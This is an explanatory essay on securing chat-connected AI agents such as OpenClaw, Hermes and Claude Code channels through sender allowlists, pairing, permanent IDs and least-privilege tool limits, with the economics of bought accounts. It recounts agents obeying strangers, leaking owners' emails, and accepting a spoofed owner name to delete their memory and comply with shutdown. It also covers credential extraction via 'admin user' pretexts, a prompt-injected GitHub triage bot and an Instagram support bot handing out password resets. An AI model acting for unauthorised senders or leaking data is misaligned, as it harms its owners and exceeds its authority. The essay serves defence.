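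The 58% shouldn't be used as a setting for a real bot. Players in the game meet at random and all stand to gain from dealing with strangers, but the owner of a private assistant has little to gain from them. A cheated player never loses more than 2 points, but a stranger who gets an assistant to reveal its owner's passwords can do far more damage than any dues would make up for. Everyone in the game can see every name's history, whereas a private bot sees only the messages sent to it. All three differences favour more distrust than the game requires. A shop's customer-service bot is much closer to the game, because turning newcomers away costs the shop money.

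### How late real blocklists are

Researchers have measured blocklists of websites much more thoroughly than blocklists of senders. The two are comparable because a criminal can replace a web address about as easily as an account.

The best-known measurement is now several years old. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked 4.8 million victims who visited phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords, between October 2018 and September 2019. Many of these pages load images from the real company's own servers, which allowed the researchers to observe the visits with the help of a large financial company. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security organisations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak, about five hours before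 the campaign ended. About 62% of the victims' visits came before detection, when no blocklist could have stopped them.

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months, checking each one every 30 minutes. Half of the sites were gone within about five and a half hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed 18.4% of them. It took a median of 5.8 hours to do so, though a few very slow cases raised the average to 4.5 days. About 84% of the listed sites were already offline by the time Google listed them.

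Over the same months, Lee and colleagues collected more than 10 million entries from Google's list. Their sample of phishing sites came from a clearinghouse that Google doesn't belong to, and Google may have listed many sites that the clearinghouse missed. The 18.4% therefore measures overlap with one large feed, not a share of all phishing. They also measured delays from when somebody reported each site, so the real delays were longer. One campaign aimed at Instagram users changed its redirecting addresses nine times within 24 hours, so a list of exact addresses would have needed nine new entries.

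The most recent figures come from *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers ran an AI investigator on newly registered websites for 28 days and confirmed 4,042 scams. When the scams were discovered, four common protection tools (Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen, Malwarebytes Browser Guard and Norton Safe Web) each caught between 15.2% and 20.1% of them, and all four together caught 27.5%. A week later, each tool caught between 31.3% and 46.1%. These later rates are probably higher than they would otherwise have been, because the researchers had reported every site to all four.

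Coverage was much better for familiar kinds of attack. The tools together caught 61.2% of the sites that tried to steal passwords, but only 17.4% of the other scams. Fake-invoice sites fell in between. Each tool caught 19% to 28% of them at first, and the median delay was 24 to 41 hours, depending on the tool. Someone who pays an invoice the day it arrives would often pay before the site is listed.

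All these studies count websites, but a website harms no one if nobody visits it. Oest and colleagues found that the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so a blocklist focused on large campaigns could protect most people while missing most sites. Such a blocklist wouldn't help someone whose attacker built a site or opened an account just to target them.

WhatsApp publishes monthly figures for senders in India, as regulations there require. It banned 8.18 million Indian accounts in January 2026, according to ABP Live's *जनवरी 2026 में बड़ा एक्शन!* (2026), a Hindi news report. By October the number had fallen to 4.43 million, as Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026) reports. The fall could mean less abuse or less detection. But the share of accounts that WhatsApp banned before any user had reported them was about 24% in both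 months, and Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* (2026) gives nearly the same share for April. If the other bans followed a user's report, about three in four bans came only after someone complained. The owner of a single bot sees much less than WhatsApp, which can watch accounts from the moment they register.

### Making a new identity expensive

Owners can share a blocklist to limit attackers who message many bots. Suppose 1,000 owners each keep their own list, and each blocks an account after it sends 20 messages. The account can send 20,000 messages before the last owner blocks it. If the owners share a list, it may send only about 20 in total. But sharing doesn't help against an attacker who wants one particular owner's files, because no other owner has seen the account.

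Blocklists can also catch sites that nobody has reported yet if their entries are patterns. *PhishLumos (2025)* describes a system that takes one known phishing address and writes rules to match the rest of the campaign. The rules found 77,391 addresses that were not in the researchers' data, and at least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of them. One engine out of 90 is weak confirmation, and the remaining fifth may include harmless sites as well as well-hidden phishing sites. Even so, the result is good evidence against the claim that blocklists can only react to known attacks. The system still needs one known address from each campaign, and it works only while the attackers' sites have something in common. Sellers of phone verifications have already adapted to this kind of rule. Many platforms learned to refuse virtual numbers, which often carry a label showing that they come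 from a bulk provider, so the better vendors use physical SIM cards, whose numbers are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

Expensive SIM cards and identity checks raise c directly. According to the Cambridge index, the average verification costs $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in the UK. At the Japanese price, the attacker's $100 buys 20 accounts instead of 200. However, attackers can avoid one country's rules by using another country's numbers. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling other countries' numbers. National rules are more effective on WhatsApp and Telegram, where users can see the country code, than on Facebook, where attackers can use accounts from any country.

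Buying an account pays off if its price c is less than mpV, where m is the number of messages sent per account, p is the chance that a message succeeds, and V is the value of a success. If, for illustration, each account sends 20 messages and one message in 1,000 succeeds, a fraud worth $100 justifies paying up to $2 for an account, so the Japanese price would stop it. A forged invoice worth $2,000 justifies paying up to $40, and none of the prices above is close to $40.

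Charging everyone $40 would also keep out honest people. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this problem with a game in which rich players feel a loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. The entry fee must be at least 100 points to offset the 1 point a rich player gains by cheating. A poor player who stays for ten rounds can expect only about 10 points in total, so the poor player never joins. They add that the best single fee will often shut out some honest players and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

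Faster blocking lowers m instead, but platforms that act on weaker evidence make more mistakes. On August 3, 2026, WhatsApp placed some accounts under review and cut them off from every feature, typically for up to 24 hours. Some of their owners relied on the app for work. Gulf News' *WhatsApp accounts under review* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Sometimes we get this wrong". WhatsApp didn't disclose how many people it had locked out.

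Reputation scores avoid some of these errors, since the system can limit an account without banning it. But they only help against new accounts if accounts with no history start with low scores. This again puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and the more strictly the system treats unknown accounts, the closer it comes to refusing by default. For example, an owner who lets new accounts ask only about opening hours has a default-deny rule for all their other requests.

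Verifying identities is the strongest way to stop blocked attackers from returning under new names. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person one identifier per community and never replaces it. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify an identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members can then stay anonymous but cannot escape a bad record by changing identifiers. The scheme depends on an intermediary that everyone trusts and that can check who people really are, which is the central authority Douceur found necessary.

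If such a system worked perfectly, the attacker with $100 would have one account and 20 messages. At one success per 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one success would be about 2%, compared with about 98% for the 4,000 messages that $100 buys today. That would be a very large improvement for a shop's bot, which has to accept messages from strangers. A private assistant's allowlist of five already blocks all 20 messages, and the owner doesn't have to wait for anyone to build the system.

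## How a messaging bot treats a stranger

An allowlist of five friends keeps out bought accounts, but the owner will eventually want to add a sixth. The owner then has to find that friend's account number and make sure it belongs to them. OpenClaw's developers designed pairing for this step.

In September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed four policies for direct messages. Besides pairing, they were "disabled", which suits a bot that works only in groups; "allowlist", which never offers unlisted senders a code; and "open". According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, a bot set to "open" still admits only the accounts on its list unless its owner adds the wildcard.

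### From first message to approval

Suppose Ana sends a question to her brother Luis's Telegram bot. Her account isn't on the list, so the software creates a request and replies with a code of eight capital letters and digits. Until Luis approves the request, none of her messages reach the model. Ana gives him the code, and he types it into an approval command on the machine that runs the bot. The software then saves her account number in a file of approved senders and combines that file with the list in his settings. From then on, her messages reach the model.

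The code expires after an hour, and the bot doesn't repeat it if Ana writes again before then. Each chat platform can have at most three pending requests, and the software ignores further ones until somebody approves a request or one expires. A spammer with hundreds of accounts can therefore send Luis only about 72 requests a day, and none of the spammer's messages reach the model. However, someone who keeps three requests pending can stop Ana from getting a code, and three WhatsApp accounts cost about $3 at the prices in the Cambridge index. Luis can still add her account number to the list himself.

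An attacker is very unlikely to guess a code. The software leaves out 0, O, 1 and I because people confuse them, so if it uses all the other letters and digits, there are 32⁸, or about 1.1 trillion, possible codes. A random guess has about a three-in-a-trillion chance of matching one of three pending requests. The greater risk is that Luis approves the wrong person, because the code shows only that whoever gave it to him can read the account that received it. A stranger could set Ana's name as a display name, write to Luis from an unfamiliar number and say "it's Ana, here's my code", and the code would work. Luis should get the code from Ana in person or call her on a number he already has.

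If nobody has configured an owner, the first sender Luis approves becomes the owner, who can use privileged commands and answer the bot's requests for permission to run something. Later approvals only let senders message the bot directly. If Luis tried out a new bot by approving a friend, he could put the friend in charge of it, so he should approve his own account first.

Other products use much the same procedure. Claude Code's chat channels let a programmer message a running session of Anthropic's agent from Telegram, Discord or iMessage. On Telegram and Discord, the programmer uses a code to pair an account. Anthropic then recommends restricting access to that account, after which the bot silently drops messages from everyone else. On iMessage, the programmer's own texts pass automatically, and the programmer adds other people by hand. In Claude Code, pairing is mainly a way to set up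 the list, while in OpenClaw it stays on unless the owner changes the policy. Leaving it on is more convenient for a family, but any stranger who writes learns that the account has a bot.

According to its security documentation, Hermes Agent, an assistant from the AI company Nous Research, lets the owner choose whether the bot sends an unknown person a code, ignores them, or sends one polite refusal and then ignores them for 24 hours. It ignores unknown email senders by default, because an inbox may hold unread mail unrelated to the bot, and with pairing on it would send codes to newsletters and delivery companies. The limits on codes match OpenClaw's, and Hermes adds a one-hour lockout after five failed approval attempts.

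Hermes refuses everyone if the owner has configured nothing. Otherwise it checks a series of permissions in order, starting with a switch that admits every user of one platform, and the first match admits the sender. If the owner turns on that switch for a test and forgets to turn it off, the lists for that platform have no effect. A code expires after an hour, but the person it admits keeps access until the owner revokes it, so a former colleague may stay on the list without the owner noticing.

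### Why groups have their own rules

Ana's approval lets her write to the bot privately, but it doesn't let her use the bot in a group chat, even one that Luis also belongs to. OpenClaw's *Groups* warns that people often confuse the two permissions. A group message must pass a check of the general policy for groups, then of whether the owner has listed this group and this sender, and last of whether the message mentions the bot. By default the policy is "allowlist", so a bot whose owner has listed no groups ignores all group messages.

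One good reason for the separation is that only Ana reads the answer to a private question, while an answer in a group goes to everybody there, including people Luis has never approved. The early tester who got the bot to post its owner's directory structure did it in a group chat.

A coding error can also break the separation between approval for private messages and approval for groups. Vulners' *OpenClaw has a BlueBubbles group allowlist mismatch via DM pairing-store fallback* describes such a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, a program that links iMessage to other software. The group check also used the file of people approved by pairing, so someone approved only for private messages could pass it.

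By default, the bot responds in a group only when a message mentions it or, on several platforms, replies to one of its own messages. This requirement keeps the bot from answering every message, but it is not a security check, because anyone in the group can type the bot's name. OpenClaw therefore checks the sender first, and an unlisted person cannot get past that check by replying to the bot.

Requiring people to mention the bot doesn't keep their other messages from the model. The software stores messages that don't mention the bot and supplies them as background the next time somebody does mention it. This is one way a stranger's words can arrive with an approved person's request. An owner can turn this off by setting the number of stored messages to zero.

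OpenClaw's developers nevertheless call it normal to set the group policy to "open" for a private room whose members the owner trusts, such as a family or a team. Any member can then use the bot. This is still a form of default-deny, because the chat platform keeps out everyone who isn't on the room's membership list. But someone other than the owner may control that list. If a cousin adds a new boyfriend to the family chat, the boyfriend can use the bot with the same authority as everyone else, without Luis's approval. In the sample settings the policy also covers a whole platform, so Luis would have to check which other groups the bot belongs to. On a few workplace chat systems, OpenClaw goes further and trusts every member of the workspace by default.

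Anthropic's *Channels reference* tells developers who connect Claude Code to a chat service to check the sender's identity rather than the room, because checking only the room would let anyone in an approved group put text into the session. People who can reply through a channel may also be able to approve or refuse the agent's use of tools, so a room check could let every member approve tool use on the owner's behalf.

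Anthropic's rule is safer for any bot that can reach somebody's files. OpenClaw's exception is reasonable for a small room where the owner decides who joins, and OpenClaw's settings also allow a compromise. In one sample configuration, everyone in a group can ask the bot questions, but nobody can have it read or write files, and only one listed sender can have it run commands.

### Agents that answered anyone

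A trial at a university laboratory in early 2026 gives some idea of what happens when the model has to decide whom to obey. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner, an email account and access to a Discord server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them.

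Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, away from anybody's personal computer, but it had an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights. It had no limits on its tools and could rewrite its own operating instructions. The laboratory also wanted people other than the owners to reach the agents. OpenClaw's default policies would have required an owner to approve these people first.

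In the second case study, a researcher who owned neither of the two Claude agents asked them to run commands, list and transfer files, and look things up online. The agents complied with most of the requests, including some that had no evident purpose and did nothing for the owner. Another researcher asked an agent, Ash, for a list of recent emails and said that time was short. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly unrelated to the person asking, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails.

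The agents refused some openly suspicious requests, such as one for their configuration files, but their refusals were unreliable. One agent refused to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner but gave the stranger the owner's private email address in the same exchange. In a separate test, an agent refused to give a non-owner a Social Security number contained in an email, then sent the full email, including the number, when asked for it.

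Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not measure how often agents obey strangers. Later models may refuse more often. But whether a request is harmful often depends on who is making it, and an agent that judges requests only by how reasonable they seem will miss this. For example, a request for a list of 124 emails is ordinary from an owner but may be harmful from a stranger.

NVIDIA's security testers found the same weakness in agents that companies had deployed for real work. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reported on six months of assessments, mostly of agents connected to chat. The most common failure was a lack of access control. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the company's internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often extract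 them for use elsewhere. Telling the agent that they were "debugging" or were "admin users" frequently helped.

The strangers in these cases were colleagues who were allowed on the network but not allowed to act as the person whose credentials the agent held. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents its team tested, so we don't know how many "most common" represents. Its testers, acting as attackers, found that agents that did not respond to unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. They recommend limiting each agent to named users and, for each request, giving it no more permissions than the requester has.

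An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, had consequences outside the company. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, the trouble began on December 21, 2025, when Cline set up a bot to sort issues, the problem reports that people file on its GitHub page. Claude read each new issue and could run commands. The setting for who could start the bot contained a wildcard, so anyone with a GitHub account could start it. Text in an issue could mislead Claude into running an attacker's commands.

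The bot had little authority and could not change Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with a nightly job that had the passwords for publishing new versions, and an attacker who controlled the bot could use that storage to reach the job. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published the finding on February 9. It then removed the bot within 30 minutes, 50 days after switching it on. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one and left an exposed token active.

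On February 17 somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, harmless software they had not asked for. Cline found no other changes and no sign that anyone had taken user data. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the unknown actor "reportedly" got the token through the bot.

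Rizwan calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to a command line. Cline fixed this by removing the bot and limiting any future one to reading, with no command line. An allowlist of senders would have been awkward, because a public project wants problem reports from strangers.

### A bot that has to answer everyone

The sender check on a shop's customer-service bot also has to admit everyone, so the bot's security depends on what it can do for a stranger.

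Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* offers a simple test. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

- It processes input that nobody has vetted.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

A public bot always has the first property, unvetted input, so under this rule it can have only one of the others. It might look up private records without being able to change or send anything, or it might book appointments without access to private records. Cline's bot took unvetted input and could use a command line, and the shared storage provided a route to the passwords.

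Meta's support assistant for Instagram did not fit the rule either. Meta introduced it in March 2026 to handle account problems from start to finish, including password resets, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. At the end of May, instructions for misusing it spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers briefly put pro-Iranian messages on accounts including those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Meta said on June 1 that it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day.

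The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* attributes the flaw to the assistant treating whoever it was talking to as the account's owner. The attackers didn't need to hide instructions in a document. They asked for password resets, which a support bot can legitimately do, on accounts they didn't own. Removing one of the three properties would have limited the damage, and so would a fixed rule in the software that a reset always requires confirmation through a contact already on the account, whatever the model concludes from the conversation.

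Rules of this kind also affect whether an attack is profitable. For a profit, the price of an account, c, must be less than mpV, where m is the number of messages per account, p is the chance that a message succeeds, and V is the value of a success. A shop can do little about c, and lowering m too far annoys customers. It has some influence on p through its choice of model, but V depends directly on what the bot can give away.

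At the WhatsApp price of $1.02, with 20 messages per account and one success in 1,000, an attack pays only if a success is worth more than $51. A bot that can issue a $20 voucher is therefore not worth attacking, but one that can refund $200 is. If somebody discovers a wording that works one time in ten, the threshold falls to 51 cents, and the $20 voucher becomes worth attacking. A cap on each voucher is therefore too weak by itself. A daily cap of, say, $200 on everything the bot hands out limits the day's loss to $200 however persuasive the attackers become, although they could use up the day's vouchers before real customers got any.

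An owner who uses OpenClaw for this job has to change several settings besides the sender policy. By default, all direct messages go into one continuing conversation, which is handy for one person who switches between apps. In a shop, the model could repeat one customer's address to another, so OpenClaw advises a separate session for each sender when several people write to the bot. The wildcard also lets everyone on that platform use the bot's typed control commands unless the owner sets a separate list for those commands. OpenClaw does not support sharing one gateway among people who don't trust each other, so a shopkeeper should not run the public bot on the same gateway as a private assistant.

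*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) covers ten applications. For a customer-service chatbot, it recommends a pattern called the action selector, in which the model can only pick from actions that the developers have defined in advance. A shop's list might contain "give the opening hours", "show the status of an order" and "pass the conversation to a member of staff". A manipulative message can still make the model pick the wrong action, but it can't make the bot issue a refund, because refunds aren't on the list.

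The software behind each entry still has to make its own checks. Before it shows an order's status, for example, it could send a code to the email address the customer gave when buying. When someone has an unusual problem that no other entry fits, the most useful entry is the one that leads to a member of staff, who can ask questions and has the authority to make an exception.

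## What identifies a sender on the list

Luis's private bot recognises his sister Ana by comparing one of the identifiers that the chat platform supplies with each message against the entries on a list. A Telegram message from Ana carries a numeric user ID, which Telegram assigned to her account and which never changes. It may also carry a handle such as @ana, which she chose and can give up, and a display name, which she can change to anything, including somebody else's name.

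An allowlist protects its owner only if outsiders cannot choose the value of the field it compares. The software admits a message if that field matches an entry on the list. To match a permanent ID, a stranger has to take over a listed account, but to match a display name, they can type it into a settings page. One account can use every name on the list in turn.

### Names that other people can take

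The developers of OpenClaw's adapters often compared the wrong field. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of the program in which each flaw occurred, and examined the code changes that fixed some of them. The channel interface, where messages from chat platforms enter, accounted for 119 advisories (25.3%), second only to the gateway's own connections, with 121.

The closer reading covers only the 35 channel advisories in a February snapshot. Changeable identity fields caused 13 of these, the largest group but not a majority. Another 12 came from adapters that leaked credentials or let injected text through, and 10 from adapters that failed to verify where a message came from. We can infer little from this snapshot about the 84 channel advisories that came later. Advisories also count flaws that people found and reported, not attacks that succeeded.

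One of the 13 concerned Nextcloud Talk, the chat part of a file-sharing suite that organisations run on their own servers. Each message carries its sender's permanent ID and display name. Suppose an owner listed "alice", the permanent ID of a colleague. OpenClaw compared the entry with the sender's ID and, if they didn't match, with the sender's display name. Anyone with an account on that server could change their display name to "alice" and use the bot, even though the owner had correctly listed an ID. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates this one critical, although it affected only people who had installed an optional plugin.

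OpenClaw accepted Telegram handles as allowlist entries, so owners could identify a sender by a name that might later belong to someone else. Handles are unique, so a stranger cannot copy @alice while Alice has it. But if she releases it, anyone can claim it and pass the check as her. An attacker would have to wait for a listed handle to become free, which is probably why OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) rates this flaw only medium.

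The developers repaired both adapters by removing code. The Nextcloud matching function no longer receives the display name and can no longer report a match by name, so the compiler flags any other code that still relies on such a match. In the Telegram adapter, the developers deleted the comparison with handles. One of OpenClaw's automated tests had confirmed that a listed handle let its holder into a group, which showed that the feature worked but not that it was safe. The developers kept the test and reversed the result it expects.

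Dropping support for handles would have locked out every friend listed by handle, so the developers extended a repair command to look up each handle on Telegram and replace it with a numeric ID. The command needs the bot's access token, and OpenClaw's developers promise only a best effort, so some entries may remain as handles, which no longer admit anyone. A wrong conversion would be worse than a failed one because it could admit a stranger. The lookup presumably finds whoever holds the handle when the command runs, so if Alice gave hers up a month earlier and someone else took it, that person's permanent ID goes on the list. An owner with old entries should confirm each converted ID with the friend.

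Suwansathit and colleagues found the same error in the adapters for Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage, among others. They blame the way the project was organised. Developers wrote 15 adapters separately, each following one platform's conventions, and chose which field to trust each time. The platforms' documentation distinguishes permanent fields from changeable ones, but developers kept choosing the readable, changeable ones. The researchers recommend requiring every adapter to identify senders through a single shared function, which they argue would have prevented all 13 flaws.

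Later events support this argument. Discord was already among the 13, and in June 2026 OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) described another flaw there, which let a user get access meant for somebody else by changing their display name to match a list entry. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.7. According to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, name matching is now off by default, and owners who want it must turn on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". OpenClaw's audit command also warns owners whose lists depend on changeable names, email addresses or tags on six platforms, including Slack and Microsoft Teams.

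Numeric IDs are hard to recognize, which may explain why people keep asking for names. An owner who might notice the name of a colleague who left last year won't recognize that person's nine-digit number. The simplest remedy is to say whose each number is in a comment, which the software ignores. Pairing at least saves the owner from choosing which identifier to enter, because OpenClaw saves the number of the account that received the code, and Anthropic does the same for Claude Code on Telegram and Discord.

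The software also has to compare the number properly. OpenClaw's phone call extension had an allowlist of callers, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026), it accepted calls with no caller ID and checked only whether a number ended in the listed digits. If an owner had listed a number without its country code, a caller from another country whose number ended in the same digits would have reached an agent that could use tools.

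The bot also has to check that the number came from the platform. Some platforms deliver messages by sending a request to the bot's web address, and anyone who learns the address can send a request there with Ana's number in it. To prevent this, the platform uses a secret it shares with the bot to compute a code from each message. The bot repeats the computation and discards the message if the codes differ. The 10 advisories about unverified messages concerned adapters that skipped this step, often through an exception for requests that seemed to come through a trusted local connection. For Twilio, a telephone service, the exception was an option described in the documentation as "less secure". Where such an exception applied, an allowlist of permanent IDs gave little protection, because an attacker could put a listed ID in the request.

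### A copied name in a new channel

A model that has to identify the sender itself may have even less information than a badly written adapter. Shapira and colleagues tested this in their university trial. A researcher repeatedly asked the agent Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

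The researcher, still using the name Chris, opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, so it had no record of the suspicious requests and no earlier ID to compare with the new one. It inferred from the display name and tone that it was talking to its owner. The researcher got Ash to comply with a shutdown request, delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, change its name and reassign administrative access.

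This was one demonstration on one agent, so it gives no success rate. But the model and the false name were the same both times, and the outcome depended on whether the earlier messages were in the model's context. An attacker can usually control that by choosing where to start a conversation.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that the model has it in every channel. They warn that this works only within Discord and becomes much harder when an agent uses several services. Chris's Discord ID, for example, can't verify an email signed "Chris". The suggestion would probably have stopped this attack, but it leaves the comparison to the model, which might believe a sender who claims to have lost the original account. Code that compares IDs ignores such claims and applies the same rule in new and old channels.

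If the laboratory had approved the researcher as a visitor, a sender check in code would not have been enough. The software would also have had to restrict the tools for deleting and changing files to Chris's ID. OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* describes such settings, in which an owner can give each sender a different set of tools and a denial at any level blocks the tool. Luis could let Ana ask questions without letting her account change files, and that limit would hold even if a stranger fooled the model into thinking she was Luis.

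### Lists that admit more people than they name

An allowlist with the right identifiers can still fail if the software handles it incorrectly. A bot with an empty allowlist should refuse everyone, but some programmers take an empty list to mean that the owner hasn't set any restriction, so their code accepts every sender.

OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) records this error in OpenClaw's BlueBubbles plugin, which connects it to iMessage. If the owner had chosen pairing or a strict allowlist and the list was still empty, the plugin treated unknown senders as approved. A newly installed bot is likely to be in that state, because pairing is the default and the owner hasn't approved anyone.

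Removing an entry from an allowlist should never admit anyone new. If a bot treats an empty allowlist as allowing everyone, an owner who deletes the only friend on the list opens the bot to everybody, including that friend. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, because an empty list looks like the strictest setting.

The developers rated the flaw medium severity because the plugin is optional and strangers often cannot reach the Apple account behind a personal bot, according to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026). They consider the risk higher if the account is public or the agent has broad permissions. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the shared function so that it refuses everyone when the list is empty. But GitLab's *OpenClaw's Synology Chat dmPolicy=allowlist failed open on empty allowedUserIds* (2026) reports the same error in a plugin for another chat service, in that version and in 2026.2.23.

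For Telegram, OpenClaw now rejects a configuration that combines the "allowlist" policy with an empty list, so the owner has to list who may write or choose another policy. An empty list is still permissive elsewhere. If a platform's sender list is empty and the owner has set no separate list for typed control commands, OpenClaw warns that those commands are "effectively open". The direct-message policy still applies first, so a stranger would have to get past it to use them.

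Discord channels work in a similar way by design. If an owner lists a server without naming any of its channels, the bot works in every channel it can see there. As soon as the owner adds one channel, the bot works only in that one. OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges that this surprises people who add a channel only to give it special settings and find that the bot has gone silent elsewhere. They will notice the silence, but an owner who deletes the last channel entry may not notice for some time that the bot now answers in every channel it can see.

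A wildcard has a clear meaning, but owners forget it is there, and software may apply it more widely than they intended. An owner who puts an asterisk in the sender list so that customers can write to a bot does not mean to give them an owner's powers. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in which, on some platforms, the software also used the asterisk to decide who could give owner-only commands, including ones for settings and debugging, if the owner had not explicitly named a command owner. The flaw did not by itself give strangers the owner's tools or access to the machine, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.21. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a related flaw in which a wildcard in one channel's owner list could carry over to another channel.

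Where two lists overlap, the effect of a wildcard depends on which list takes priority. On Telegram, an asterisk on one bot account doesn't open it to the public if the owner's accounts share a narrow common list. On Discord, an asterisk on one channel opens that channel to any sender, even if the server-wide list is narrow. Both rules are defensible, and Discord's is convenient for a public help channel, but an owner used to Telegram's rule could accidentally open a Discord channel to everyone. OpenClaw's audit treats wildcard sender rules as a sign that several people share the bot. Its automatic repair tightens open group policies, but the documented repairs don't include removing an asterisk from a sender list, so the owner has to do that by hand.

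Approvals can also apply where the owner never meant them to. The BlueBubbles plugin let approvals for private messages count in groups, a flaw GitLab also lists. GitLab's *OpenClaw DM pairing-store identities could satisfy group allowlist authorization* (2026) reports a general version of the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-31991* (2026) reports it for Signal. OpenClaw's Telegram documentation dates the separation of private and group approvals to version 2026.2.25, but the BlueBubbles plugin still mixed them in that version. All three advisories list 2026.2.26 as the fixed version.

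The developers describe the BlueBubbles leak as a limited inconsistency that gave nobody control of the machine. That's fair for a family bot, where the worst result might be Ana using it in a group that Luis had reserved for himself. The leak matters more in a workplace room where the bot can read company files. An outsider approved for private questions could have the answers posted in that room, or ask for things meant only for staff.

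In this case the software recognised Ana correctly but checked the wrong list. An approval applies to a person in a particular place, so a program that stores only the person doesn't record where the approval applies. OSV's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026) describes the reverse mistake, in which the software could accept a conversation's identifier where it should have required a sender's. An entry that matched a group would then have let any member of that group give commands.

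### The right account in the wrong hands

Even if the software avoids all these errors, a permanent ID identifies an account, not the person using it. Someone who steals Ana's unlocked phone, or talks her into revealing the login code that WhatsApp texts her, can write to Luis's bot from her account and pass every check, because the ID stays the same. The attackers who got Instagram accounts from Meta's support assistant would also have passed any check on those accounts' identifiers.

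An allowlist reduces this danger by limiting the number of accounts worth stealing. If each listed person has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 5% for a list of five, 11% for a list of 12, and 39% for a list of 50. The 1% is only an illustration, and an attacker who wants a particular owner's files will look for the most careless person on the list. Each addition gives the attacker another account to try, which is a reason to remove people who no longer use the bot.

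What a thief can do with the account depends on what the list controls. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns programmers that a hijacked messaging account can become "a compromised permission gate", because the sender list may also determine who can approve the agent's use of tools. A thief with the programmer's phone could ask the agent to delete a folder and then approve the deletion. Approval requests protect the owner from a misled model, but not from someone who has the device used to answer them.

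An owner can avoid this by answering approval requests at the computer and using the phone only to send work. This is less convenient, since a chat channel is partly meant to keep an agent working while its owner is out. The owner can compromise by approving harmless actions by phone and leaving payments, deletions and changes to the lists for the computer. If Luis has limited Ana's tools, a thief with her phone can ask the bot about the family calendar but can't run commands. Luis's own account is still the most valuable to a thief because it has the owner's permissions.

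Claude Code also limits how long a stolen account is useful. According to the handbook, a channel runs only after a user names it for the session, and a company can turn channels off for all its staff or allow only approved plugins. An OpenClaw bot that runs day and night gives a thief more time to use the account.

After a theft, the owner has to remove the account everywhere the software keeps it. If Ana's number is both in Luis's settings and in OpenClaw's file of pairing approvals, deleting it only from the settings would leave the thief with access. For a bot with a single owner, OpenClaw recommends using an explicit list of numeric IDs rather than relying on earlier pairing approvals. An explicit list also makes it easier to revoke access. If Luis loses his own phone, he also has to check the separate list of command owners.

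Luis can only do this if he knows about the theft. Ana will notice a missing phone within hours, but she may not notice that somebody has logged in to her account on a second device, and the bot will keep answering both of them. For requests where a mistake would be serious, Luis can have the bot wait until he has phoned her to confirm.

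## Untrusted text that arrives through approved people

Even when Luis writes to his bot from his own phone, other people may have written most of what the model reads. He might quote a stranger's message, mention the bot in the middle of a group conversation or ask about a web page. The sender check covers only the account that sent the message.

### Starting the agent and being read by it

In OpenClaw, the policies for direct messages and groups control who can start the agent. A separate setting, "contextVisibility", controls whose words the software adds from the chat platform when an approved person writes. The default value, "all", keeps everyone's words, while "allowlist" keeps only those of approved senders. "allowlist_quote" also keeps a message that the approved person explicitly quotes. Luis would need this if he replied to a stranger's message in a group and asked the bot what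 it meant.

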